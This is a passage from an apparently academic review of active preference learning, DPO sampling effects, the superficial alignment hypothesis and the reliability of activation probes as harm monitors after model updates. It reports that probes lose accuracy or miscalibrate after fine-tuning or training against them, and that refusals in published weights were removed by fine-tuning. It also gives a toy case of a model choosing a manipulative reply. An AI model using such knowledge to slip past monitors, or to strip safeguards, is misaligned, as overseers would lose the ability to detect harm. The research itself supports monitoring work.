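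This calculation also assumes that everyone has the same cutoff. If half put it at message 300 and half at 700, an algorithm that looks for a single cutoff may settle almost anywhere in between.

### Uncertainty and information gain

The simplest rule for choosing questions is uncertainty sampling, which picks the case whose answer the model is least able to predict. If *p* is the predicted probability of "harassment", the uncertainty in bits is

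*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

The uncertainty measure is 1 when *p* is 0.5 and 0 when *p* is 0 or 1. When *p* is 0.5, the model may not have learned enough about a message, or it may have learned that people split evenly on it. Tamuz, Liu and colleagues (2011) warn in *Adaptively Learning the Crowd Kernel* that asking more questions about an even split is a waste.

Expected information gain separates the two. The researcher keeps several candidate models that all fit the answers so far and computes

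gain = *H*(average of their predictions) − average of *H*(each prediction).

*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula for preference data. The table applies it to three messages with two candidate models.

| Message | Predictions | Uncertainty | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| An obvious threat | 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.08 bits | 0 |
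| One on which people split evenly | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1 bit | 0 |
| One that the candidates disagree about | 0.95 and 0.05 | 1 bit | 0.71 bits |

Only the answer about the last message would help decide between the candidates. But if all the candidates make the same mistake, the formula gives an expected gain of zero for the question that would reveal it, so the algorithm never selects that question.

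### How many triplets a map needs

Similarity judgments need far more questions, because they have to place many items along many dimensions. Studdiford and colleagues used a known bound to estimate how many judgments they needed for 128 concepts in 30 dimensions:

128 × 30 × log₂(128) ≈ 26,900.

We can read this formula as the halving example repeated for each coordinate. Each of the 128 concepts has 30 coordinates, and locating a concept on each one takes about log₂(128) = 7 yes-or-no answers. The formula gives an order of magnitude, and noisy answers raise the number of answers needed.

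The 128 concepts form 341,376 possible triplets. Each triplet allows three questions of the form "is *a* more similar to *b* or *c*?", one for each choice of *a*, so there are about a million possible questions. Studdiford and colleagues asked each model 35,000 random ones and held back 20% to check the fit, leaving 28,000, just above the estimate. Random selection was sensible because a model's answers are easy to collect. A smaller set of questions would save much more effort with human participants.

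### Adaptive triplets

Tamuz and colleagues tried to find such a set. Their algorithm starts with 10 random questions about each object and builds a rough map from the answers. It then takes one object at a time, treats the positions of all the others as known, and assigns a probability to each place where that object might belong. For each candidate pair *b* and *c*, it calculates how much the answer would narrow down those places on average, and asks about the best pair. If the answers so far leave it unclear whether a lion belongs near the cats or the dogs, asking whether it is more like a tiger or a wolf would help, but asking about a tiger or a taxi would not.

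The calculation needs a model of how people answer. Theirs gives the probability of choosing *b* as roughly

δ(*a*, *c*) / [δ(*a*, *b*) + δ(*a*, *c*)],

where δ is the squared distance on the map. If *b* is at squared distance 1 and *c* at 3, people choose *b* 75% of the time. A logistic model also fitted the answers well but led to poor questions. To find out whether someone's hair has length *x* or *x* + 1, it would compare that person with a bald person and with someone whose hair has length 2*x* + 1, instead of with people whose hair is close to *x*.

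Tamuz and colleagues tested the method on 225 pictures of neckties, floor tiles and flags. They measured how well they could use the resulting map to identify a secretly chosen picture after 20 questions. A map built from 22 questions per object, 12 of them adaptive, did as well as one built from 35 random questions. Random selection therefore needed about 60% more answers. The saving from adaptive selection is useful, but far smaller than the saving from halving over random search. They expect adaptive selection to have little advantage with very few or very many answers.

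People's answers were also noisy. Two people agreed on 68% of random necktie triplets and only 58% of letter triplets. The paper equates 58% agreement with about 25% noise, but this leaves out pairs who agree on the less popular answer. With those pairs included, and if every triplet has the same split, answers divide 70–30 at 58% agreement and 80–20 at 68%.

The finished maps separated vowels from consonants with 4% error and striped flags from plain ones with no errors. But before these tests, the researchers removed ambiguous cases, including the letter *y* and flags that people might see as either striped or plain. The results therefore show that similarity questions can recover a category, but don't establish that they can locate its boundary.

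### Adaptive against random selection

Later tests of adaptive selection were less encouraging. In *NEXT*, Jamieson, Jain and colleagues had 400 people answer 50 triplet questions each about 30 computer-generated shapes that varied only in smoothness. The system assigned each question at random to one of four selection methods or to a separate test set, which gave each method about 4,000 answers. The three adaptive methods predicted the test answers no better than random selection did. Uncertainty sampling was at most slightly better at finding each shape's nearest neighbors.

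When the researchers simulated people's answers with random errors, uncertainty sampling clearly beat the other methods. They suspect that active methods aren't robust to the way real people answer, although they can't rule out a fault in their implementation. Random selection may also have been good enough by the time the researchers first evaluated the maps, after 300 answers, since the formula above gives about 300 judgments for 30 shapes in two dimensions.

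Active selection worked well in another experiment on the same system, where participants chose the funnier of two captions for a cartoon and the goal was to find the funniest of 25. The two best adaptive methods left about half as much uncertainty about their top captions as the other methods did, which corresponds to needing a quarter as many answers. Finding a winner is easier to speed up than building a map, because the algorithm can stop asking about captions that are clearly not funny, while an accurate map needs information about every item.

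*Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding* (2019) reports that one laboratory tried many selection strategies over several years, and that random triplets beat all of them. *Uncertainty Estimates for Ordinal Embeddings* (2019) also finds that elaborate schemes often fail to beat random selection, but proposes a new one that uses uncertainty estimates. Asking several people the same question can be wasteful even when answers are noisy. In simulations from *Comparison-Based Framework for Psychophysics* (2019), randomly chosen triplets gave better predictions at higher noise levels than 2,000 triplets answered several times each, with the same total number of answers.

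That advice works better for mapping a concept broadly than for finding its boundary, because a researcher has to ask many people about a disputed message to learn whether they split 60–40 on it.

### When the needed feature is missing

So far, the algorithm has searched for a boundary or a position within a given space. But people's judgments may depend on information that the hidden states don't contain, such as whether a message comes from the recipient's manager. In that case, no boundary in the space can match those judgments, even if the researcher asks more people or the algorithm chooses better questions.

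Active learning may even hide the problem. When messages that appear identical receive contradictory labels, the candidate models all learn to predict 50%. Expected information gain then falls to zero, so the algorithm stops requesting labels for those messages, treating the effect of a missing feature as human inconsistency. To correct this, the representation has to change, or the researcher has to add information about the sender.

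Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, used human judgments to learn the features of a robot's movement that matter to people, such as how close a cup comes to a laptop. People usually teach a robot through preferences, choosing the better of two movements. But someone who only cares about the laptop reveals nothing about the right height above the table. Bobu and colleagues instead showed people three movements and asked which two were most similar, without reference to any one goal.

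They trained a network φ to turn each movement into a short list of numbers, so that movements people judged similar ended up close together. For an anchor *A*, a similar movement *P* and a dissimilar one *N*, the loss is

max(‖φ(*A*) − φ(*P*)‖² − ‖φ(*A*) − φ(*N*)‖² + α, 0).

The loss is zero once the squared distance from *A* to *N* exceeds the squared distance from *A* to *P* by at least α. Each answer trains the network twice, once with each of the two similar movements as the anchor.

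In simulations, the researchers knew the four features that people were supposed to care about. They froze the trained network and tested how well a linear model could recover those features from its output. One task used a small grid and the other a robot arm, whose movements took 2,037 numbers to describe. They compared networks trained on 100 to 1,000 similarity questions with networks trained on the same number of preference questions, networks trained without human answers, and an untrained random network.

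Similarity training recovered the features best in both tasks when given enough questions. For the robot arm, it had a clear advantage in learning new preferences with 1,000 questions, but not with 100. Random networks often worked better than networks trained on preferences, perhaps because preference training picked up features that only happened to correlate with what people wanted.

The simulated people always answered according to the four features, which real people can't do. In a separate study, ten volunteers each answered 100 similarity questions about the robot arm. The network trained on their answers was about twice as good as a random one at representing the two features in that study. It also helped to predict the preferences of a person whose similarity answers had been left out of the training. But most of the volunteers had technical backgrounds, and the researchers had told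 them about the two features beforehand. The researchers also didn't repeat the comparison with preference training in this study.

*SIRL* is closer to AligNet's training on image similarities than to active learning, because its simulations used randomly chosen questions. Bobu and colleagues suggest selecting questions actively in future work. Their results indicate that the kind of question can determine which features a system learns, but their small networks started from random weights. A pretrained language model already has many features, so similarity questions might only make some of them more prominent.

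### Choosing comparisons for language models

In preference training, active learning means choosing which prompts and pairs of answers to label. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) selects prompts by the entropy of the model's answers, which it estimates as

−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*y*ₙ|*x*)

from *N* sampled answers. It also uses how certain the model's implied reward is about which answer people would prefer. Entropy is easy to calculate but an imperfect guide. A request for a poem has many possible answers even if the model knows exactly which kind people like, and because the method adds up log probabilities over tokens, long answers tend to score higher.

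Melo and colleagues tested expected information gain on a pool of more than 90,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. On its own, the formula did no better than random selection. It often selected near-duplicates, since many comparisons can look informative for the same reason, and only about 70% of the prompts in a typical batch were distinct. They added a second term that favors prompts whose hidden states in the language model differ from those of prompts already chosen.

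The combined method needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict preferences equally well on Reddit, and 68% fewer on a separate set of news summaries. The reduction on Reddit was about the same with models of 7, 70 and 140 billion parameters. This is solid evidence that active selection can help fit a reward model, but the researchers didn't use the reward model to train a language model. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) also finds that adaptive selection helps most when few human labels can be collected.

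Researchers disagree about which pairs of answers are best to label. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues for near-ties, because their outcome is the most uncertain. For *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues had 30 models answer each prompt and compared nine ways of choosing two of the answers. Their two new methods, which look for pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, did best. Data chosen with these methods matched or beat earlier datasets with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data, although the labels came from another AI model rather than people.

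Both positions can be right, because they serve different goals. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if two answers differ by 3 in reward, people prefer the better one 95% of the time, so the label adds little to what a reward model could predict. If they differ by 0.1, the label gives much more information about the exact difference, but people prefer the worse answer 48% of the time, and DPO then trains the model in the wrong direction. Choosing pairs with large differences gives cleaner training examples, but it favors clear cases over disputed ones, which is a drawback for learning a concept boundary.

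Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, compared active and random selection of answer pairs during DPO, with the model generating new answers as it trained. They used four models with up to 7 billion parameters and several AI judges. Active selection did not consistently improve how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers, and each round took about 20 times as long. However, it seemed to prevent some failures. In one set of runs with Gemma 2B, average benchmark accuracy fell by 9.55 points with random selection, with a standard deviation of 15.90 between runs, but rose by 0.06 points with active selection.

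The method that Oh and colleagues call uncertainty-based uses uncertainty only to choose prompts. Among the answers to those prompts, it picks the pairs with the largest difference in the model's implied reward, much as the best methods in *ActiveUltraFeedback* do. The two papers' results may differ because Melikidze and colleagues chose among answers from 30 models of varying quality. Answers from a single model are probably more alike, so there is less to gain from choosing between them.

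In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) choose all the pairs of answers before anyone labels them, which suits companies because they usually order labels in batches. They prove that, for DPO, the choice of pairs affects the final model's expected performance through a single information matrix, which measures how precisely the comparisons determine each direction in the model's parameters. For example, comparing two answers that differ only in politeness shows how much people value politeness but not how much they value privacy. The best set of pairs covers the directions that matter most for the final model's performance. In their experiments, choosing pairs this way consistently required fewer labels than common alternatives.

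*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes methods that choose which annotator to ask as well as which comparison to show. For a disputed message, such a method could ask someone whose view is missing from the data. But an algorithm that favors annotators it rates as expert could build one group's view of harassment into the model.

No study of active preference selection seems to compare a language model's hidden states before and after training. Melo et al. froze the language model and trained only small networks on top of it, so its hidden states couldn't change. Those networks could combine existing features in new ways but couldn't add information the hidden states lacked. The analysis by Han et al. also assumes a fixed embedding for every answer. Oh et al. and Melikidze et al. did fine-tune language models, which must have changed some hidden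 states, but they judged the results by benchmarks and answer quality. It is still unknown whether well-chosen comparisons bring a model's concepts closer to people's or just improve its answers with fewer labels.

### How the compared answers shape the result

The choice of comparisons can also change what training converges to, even with unlimited data. If people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, DPO's ideal result is the same whichever answers they compare, as long as every answer appears sometimes. Real preferences needn't follow it. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen and colleagues analyze identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that doesn't assume Bradley–Terry. With β as the strength of the KL penalty, its optimum is

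π*(*i*) ∝ π_ref(*i*) · exp(*w*ᵢ/β),

where *w*ᵢ is the probability that people prefer answer *i* to one drawn at random from the answers in the comparisons. The second answer matters because a response can win often just by facing weak competition.

Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60%, and B to C 90%, so A beats both. The table gives the optimum for two ways of sampling the comparisons, with equal starting probabilities and β = 0.1.

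| Share of A, B and C in the comparisons | Final probability of A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| 45%, 45% and 10% | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.04 |

B comes out ahead with equal sampling because it beats the weak answer C so often, but A comes out ahead when there are fewer comparisons against C, even though the preferences are the same in both rows. Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed way of sampling always puts such an overall winner first, but that a suitable one exists for each set of preferences. Such reversals can't happen when preferences are strongly ordered, meaning that among any three answers, the best beats the worst at least as reliably as it beats the middle one, and at least as reliably as the middle one beats the worst. Even then, under some further conditions, sampling the better answers more often widens the gaps in their final probabilities.

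When a model trains repeatedly on comparisons of its own answers, the risk of collapse or oscillation depends on β, λ and α. Here λ is the share of compared answers that come from the current model rather than a fixed source, and α measures how closely the reference model follows the current one. Both lie between 0 and 1. With strongly ordered preferences and α at 1, repeated training eventually puts all the probability on the top answer. With α below 1, the original reference keeps some influence, but the model can come arbitrarily close to the same collapse as λ/(β(1 − α)) grows.

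When preferences are circular, the strength of the KL penalty, β, helps determine whether the model's probabilities settle or oscillate. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 80% of the time, α is 0.5, and every compared answer comes from the current model. By the paper's formulas, the probabilities oscillate if β is below 0.2 and are certain to settle if it is above about 0.52. Using more answers from a fixed source also makes oscillation less likely.

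To test the theory, Chen and colleagues built preference tables from human ratings of answers to the same prompts, and applied the update formula for 3,000 rounds. As they raised α or λ/β, oscillation became stronger in the 118 circular cases and concentration became stronger in the 4,924 strongly ordered ones. However, they compared each pair of answers on a randomly chosen quality, so one pair might be judged on helpfulness and the next on correctness. That can produce circular preferences in a table even if no individual rater has them. The experiment also updated probabilities over four answers rather than a language model's weights, so it can't show what such loops do to hidden states.

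Over repeated rounds of feedback, a model could also learn to avoid messages that border on harassment. People would then have fewer of these messages to compare, and later training would contain less information about where harassment begins. Developers could guard against this by having people judge a fixed set of disputed messages after every round, including messages the current model would never write.

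## What internal change means for claims about alignment

Similarity scores and accurate probes are not enough to support larger claims about a model's safety. They don't establish on their own that feedback has taught the model what people mean by harm, or that fine-tuning has changed only its outward behavior. The claims that human-like concepts make a model safer, and that a harm detector built before an update can still be trusted after it, also need more evidence.

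### Learning harm from feedback

Preference data contains many judgments about which answers are harmful or dishonest. More than one concept can fit the same judgments, so a model that learns to predict them may not have learned what people mean by harm and honesty.

Suppose people label 10,000 messages, and hostile wording and unwanted pressure on the recipient always occur together. A model could learn either feature and match every label. The two concepts differ only on new kinds of message:

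| Message | Hostile wording | Unwanted pressure | People's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: "Answer me or you'll regret it, coward." | yes | yes | harassment |
| Training: "Are you free for lunch on Friday?" | no | no | harmless |
| New: "I waited outside your flat again. You looked lovely." | no | yes | harassment |
| New, from a close friend: "Happy birthday, you useless old fool!" | yes | no | harmless |

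A model that learned "hostile wording" gets both new messages wrong, and another 10,000 labels of the old kind wouldn't help. Even if 1% of the training messages separated the two concepts, the wrong concept would still match 99% of the labels. The same problem arises with honesty if raters know the answer to every training question, because saying what is true and saying what the rater believes then earn the same reward.

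In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests. The 450 training prompts used the same alarming words in safe and unsafe requests, such as killing a Python process and killing a person. On new prompts of this kind, the probes had an AUC of 0.88 to 0.93, which is the chance that a probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. On prompts from other sources, the probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions but 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Matching the wording had removed one shortcut, but the probes apparently still relied partly on others.

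This shows only what those probes learned, and the models may still have a better concept of harm. A defender of the original claim could also argue that pretraining already teaches the model the concepts people use, so feedback only has to select the right one. That makes the human concept more likely, but the model surely learns about hostile wording in pretraining too, and feedback could select that instead. To support the claim, researchers would need to test the model on cases where the plausible concepts lead to different answers, and show that its answers depend on the human one.

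### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is a well-known source of the idea that fine-tuning is only a surface layer. It proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment (here, instruction tuning and RLHF) mainly teaches it which of the formats it has already seen to use when replying to people.

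"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on just 1,000 curated examples, with no preference training. On 300 test prompts, people judged the model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as those of an OpenAI model trained with RLHF 65% of the time. The model was weaker on safety. Only 13 training examples involved toxic or malicious requests. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 among them that had malicious intent.

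Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, argued that judging answers by preference had hidden what fine-tuning adds. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 mathematics examples. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of school mathematics problems and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%, yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84% of the time. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling with more data. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), which studied a 1-billion-parameter model, similarly concludes that a little supervised fine-tuning is enough to teach the form of an answer and that reinforcement learning then improves the reasoning.

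A model can score better without gaining new abilities. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which base models, given enough attempts at each problem, solved more problems than their RLVR-trained versions. But they also cite work that checked the intermediate reasoning steps and found expanded abilities.

Part of this dispute comes from the vagueness of "knowledge" and "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a measurable quantity:

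*C*(*T*, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task *T*, given the model's weights θ.

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or a small adapter. Under this version of the hypothesis, many otherwise complex tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. With a program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, Olmo 3 32B solved 72.2% of the school mathematics problems. Without any adaptation, the three pretrained models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6%.

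Post-training greatly shortened the program Olmo 3 7B needed to score well in mathematics. Before post-training, the model needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score, while afterwards anything beyond 10,000 bits made little difference. Post-training included training data for this test, which could explain part of the effect. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also answer Raghavendra and colleagues by making the target score part of the definition, since a short program may be enough to score 70% when scoring 95% takes a much longer one.

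This version of the hypothesis has good support, but it implies little about safety, because the number of bits needed to describe a change doesn't measure its consequences. For example, a one-bit change can swap the labels "harassment" and "harmless" and reverse every classification.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) argues against the related view that fine-tuning is a removable filter over a neutral core. SFT and RLHF change the same weights that encode a model's knowledge, and the pretraining data was never neutral. In the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, political censorship is partly in the weights and partly in filters around the official app. Other groups have fine-tuned the published weights to remove many of the refusals while keeping the model's reasoning ability. A change to the weights can therefore still be fairly easy to undo.

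Measurements of hidden states also don't fit the simple view that fine-tuning only adds a surface layer. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that in OLMo 2 7B, probe accuracy for information given earlier in the prompt rose from 0.787 to 0.953 at SFT, then barely changed at DPO and RLVR. *Represented but misread* (2026) supports the surface view more. Its base-model probes still worked on the tokens of a text but worked less well where the answer forms, which suggests that fine-tuning mainly changed the readout. Fine-tuning may also be more superficial early on than after long training. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes fast suppression of behavior from slow drift in representations, and Elcock and colleagues saw hidden states keep changing while behavior recovered.

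### Shared concepts and shared values

The case for human-like concepts starts from the fact that people's values depend on how they understand a situation. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone standing in a bike lane. An observer who wrongly assumes that this person knows what a bike lane is might conclude that they want a bicycle to hit them. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues more broadly that people and AI systems must align their concepts before they can align their values.

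The 2023 paper studies inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone act and infers what they want. The usual method assumes that the person understands the environment. Rane and colleagues instead infer the person's reward *R* and their simplified picture of the environment *T̃* together:

*P*(*R*, *T̃* | actions) ∝ *P*(actions | *R*, *T̃*) · *P*(*R*, *T̃*).

In their main example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. On some routes, she can reach the bakery only through a building that she doesn't know is unlocked. Suppose she goes to the restaurant on two such walks and to the bakery on a third, when the way is open. Assume she picks her favorite 95% of the time when she believes she can reach both, and that an observer starts with even odds on her preference. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked will be 95% confident that she prefers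 fast food. An observer who instead gives her a 50% chance of not knowing will be 91% confident that she prefers the bakery.

Simulations in small mazes and human participants showed the same pattern. Of 100 participants who watched the equivalent of Alice's walks, 70% inferred the right preference. Across four scenarios, people's judgments correlated at 0.97 with the method that accounted for the walker's understanding and at 0.76 with the one that didn't, though four data points are too few to draw a strong conclusion from the difference.

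Rane and colleagues also give an upper bound on how much worse the observer can do by ignoring the person's concepts. It is

γ*R*ₘₐₓ/(1 − γ)² × mismatch,

where γ is the weight on each later step's reward relative to the step before, *R*ₘₐₓ is the largest reward, and the mismatch compares the real environment with the person's picture of it. With γ at 0.9 and a maximum reward of 1, a person who misjudges the chances of two outcomes by one percentage point each has a mismatch of 0.02. The bound is then 1.8, out of a possible total reward of 10. So a small misunderstanding could be costly, but a bound doesn't show that it will be.

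These results support a narrower conclusion than the title suggests. The successful observer represents the building as unlocked and also represents that Alice may not know this, so its concept of the city differs from hers. A model with exactly her picture of the city couldn't tell her about the shortcut. A similarity score measures whether a model and people arrange things alike, not whether the model can represent a view that differs from its own.

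### Few-shot learning and robustness

In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) looked for practical benefits of human-like representations. They compared 491 image models with more than 425,000 similarity judgments from about 1,200 people and tested how well each model learned new categories from a few examples.

Their theory treats learning as communication between a teacher and a student. The teacher describes a new object by answering triplet questions about it, but the student's own arrangement disagrees with a share ε of the answers. Each answer carries 1 − *H*(ε) bits of useful information, where *H* is the uncertainty formula from active learning. That is 0.53 bits at 10% disagreement, 0.12 at 30% and none at 50%. At 90%, it is again 0.53, because a student who knows that most answers are reversed can flip them. The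 theory therefore predicts a U-shaped curve, with better learning at very high or very low agreement with people than at moderate agreement.

The models did show such a pattern, in both few-shot learning and robustness to unusual images. The table gives average accuracy for three groups of five models.

| Test images | Most human-like | Closest to average | Least human-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs that fool most models | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
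| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

But the match with the theory is weaker than it looks. In the theory, the curve is lowest at 50% disagreement, while the statistical test measured distance from the average model, which probably agrees with people more often than chance. Models of the same design also tended to cluster. For instance, all the BEiT models had very low agreement with people and learned well from few examples, so their training may explain both.

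Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that human-like representations are often sufficient, but not necessary, for a model to learn from few examples and be robust. Their evidence that human-likeness isn't necessary is strong, but a correlation can't establish that it is sufficient. The AligNet experiment by Muttenthaler and colleagues is better evidence because it changed the representations directly, and the human judgments accounted for only a small part of its few-shot gains. A model that does better on these image tasks also isn't necessarily safe.

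### The same concept with different goals

A model can share people's concepts and still act against their interests, because a concept of harm doesn't determine how much the model avoids harm. A con artist needs an excellent understanding of trust and fear. Suppose a model chooses the reply with the highest value of

engagement − *w* · harm.

Suppose a model picks the reply with the highest total, calculated as engagement minus *w* times harm. A gentle reply scores 5 on engagement and 0 on harm, and a manipulative one scores 7 and 3. When *w* is 1, the model picks the gentle reply, 5 to 4. When *w* is 0.5, it picks the manipulative one, 5.5 to 5. Its measure of harm is accurate and identical in both cases. Zhao and colleagues found something similar in real models, which learned to accept harmful instructions while their internal representation of harm barely changed.

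Shared concepts could still help with safety by letting people give instructions that the model interprets as they intended and check more easily what it is doing. To test whether human-like concepts themselves make a model safer, researchers would need two versions of one language model that differ mainly in how human-like their concepts are. They could then compare how the two behave when harming someone would earn more reward.

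### Old probes on updated models

Suppose a company has a probe that detects harassment well, and then fine-tunes the model. The argument for keeping the probe is that fine-tuning preserves many concept directions, as Du and colleagues found for truth. Tsatsos found that instruction tuning and training on a reasoning model's outputs rotated the harm direction by 17 to 35 degrees, but the base model's probes lost at most 0.011 AUC on prompts like those they were trained on.

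Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found many more failures. Duan trained probes on two chat models and reused them without retraining after various updates to the models. Storing the weights with less precision reduced AUC by at least 0.05 in only 2% of cases, but fine-tuning with small adapters did so in 43% or more. Across all updates, the frequency of such drops also varied widely by concept, from 57% of cases for private information to 36% for harmful prompts and 8% for a probe that separated unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them.

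That last probe used the same prompt collection as Tsatsos's, so the two studies agree where they overlap most. Newly fitted probes typically recovered 98% of the lost performance, which suggests the distinction had moved within the hidden states rather than disappeared.

A stable AUC doesn't guarantee a usable probe, however. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds so that probes flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with an updated public version. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Yet AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, because it depends only on the order of the scores. The same thing happened when all four messages on the line moved 3 units to the right.

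### Rechecking a probe

A recheck should start with newly labelled messages that nobody used to build the probe or train the model. The researcher runs them through both versions of the model, with the old probe and threshold, and compares false alarms and missed cases as well as AUC. The sample has to be fairly large. If the true rate of false alarms is 1%, 1,000 harmless messages give about 10 false alarms, with a standard error of 3, while 100 would give about one.

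Some of the messages should be borderline, with a record of how people's votes split, and others should look harmful but be harmless. In Tsatsos's study, the base probes flagged 29% to 42% of alarming but harmless prompts before the update, and 38% to 68% in the reasoning models. The researcher should count how many borderline messages crossed the boundary in each direction, because a few crossings hardly affect an average.

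The next step is to fit a new probe to the updated model and compare it with the old one.

| Old probe | New probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| ranks messages well, with the same error rates | works | the old boundary still fits most cases |
| ranks messages well, with different error rates | works | the scores have shifted relative to the threshold |
| ranks messages badly | works | the distinction has moved to another direction |
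| ranks messages badly | fails | the distinction has weakened, or a linear probe can't read it at that layer |

The angle between the old and new directions is a useful description of the change, but it shouldn't decide whether an old probe still works. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied a probe for whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. In OLMo models, the base direction had a cosine of 0.72 to 0.83 with the later ones, while the directions after SFT, DPO and the final stage were nearly identical. Tsatsos found that directions unrelated to safety turned about as much as the harm direction, and that the angle didn't predict how well a probe transferred. A good new probe doesn't show that the old one still works either. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that new truth probes made fewer errors on OLMo 3 after post-training than before, at every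 number of training labels.

Finally, a causal test checks whether the model still uses the direction. The researcher adds or removes the old direction in both the original and the fine-tuned model, with random directions of the same length as a control. If removing the old direction changes the original model's verdicts on harassment but not the fine-tuned model's, the probe may still detect something the model no longer relies on.

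Some failures are easy to repair. Resetting the threshold using harmless prompts restored the false-alarm rate in all nine comparisons in the first phase of Shire and Kim's study. Duan instead mapped the new hidden states back toward the old ones, without new labels, and repaired all 111 failed cases. But Duan set a low standard for success, counting any repair that recovered half the lost AUC or raised the AUC above 0.70. Shire and Kim found that one version of this mapping left the false-alarm rate well off target in every case they checked.

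Rechecking a probe once may not be enough if training continues. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that training a model against a probe can also make that probe unreliable.

### Open models and closed models

Nearly all the evidence about hidden states comes from open models, most of them with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Duan's models had 2 and 7 billion, and the largest in Tsatsos's study had 32 billion. The strongest models are closed, so outside researchers usually see only their answers. Developers of closed models also don't release copies saved between training stages, as *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) points out, so outsiders can't separate the effect of SFT from that of preference training. Lin adds that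 they can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model's weights or from a filter around it.

Larger models may represent concepts more clearly, which could make probes more reliable, but they also go through longer and more varied post-training, which could move the hidden states further. Results from a 7-billion-parameter model can't show which effect is stronger. Outsiders can give a closed model the same disputed messages before and after an update and see which verdicts change. To find out why the verdicts changed, outsiders would need access to the model's hidden states, or the developer would have to run the tests and publish the results.
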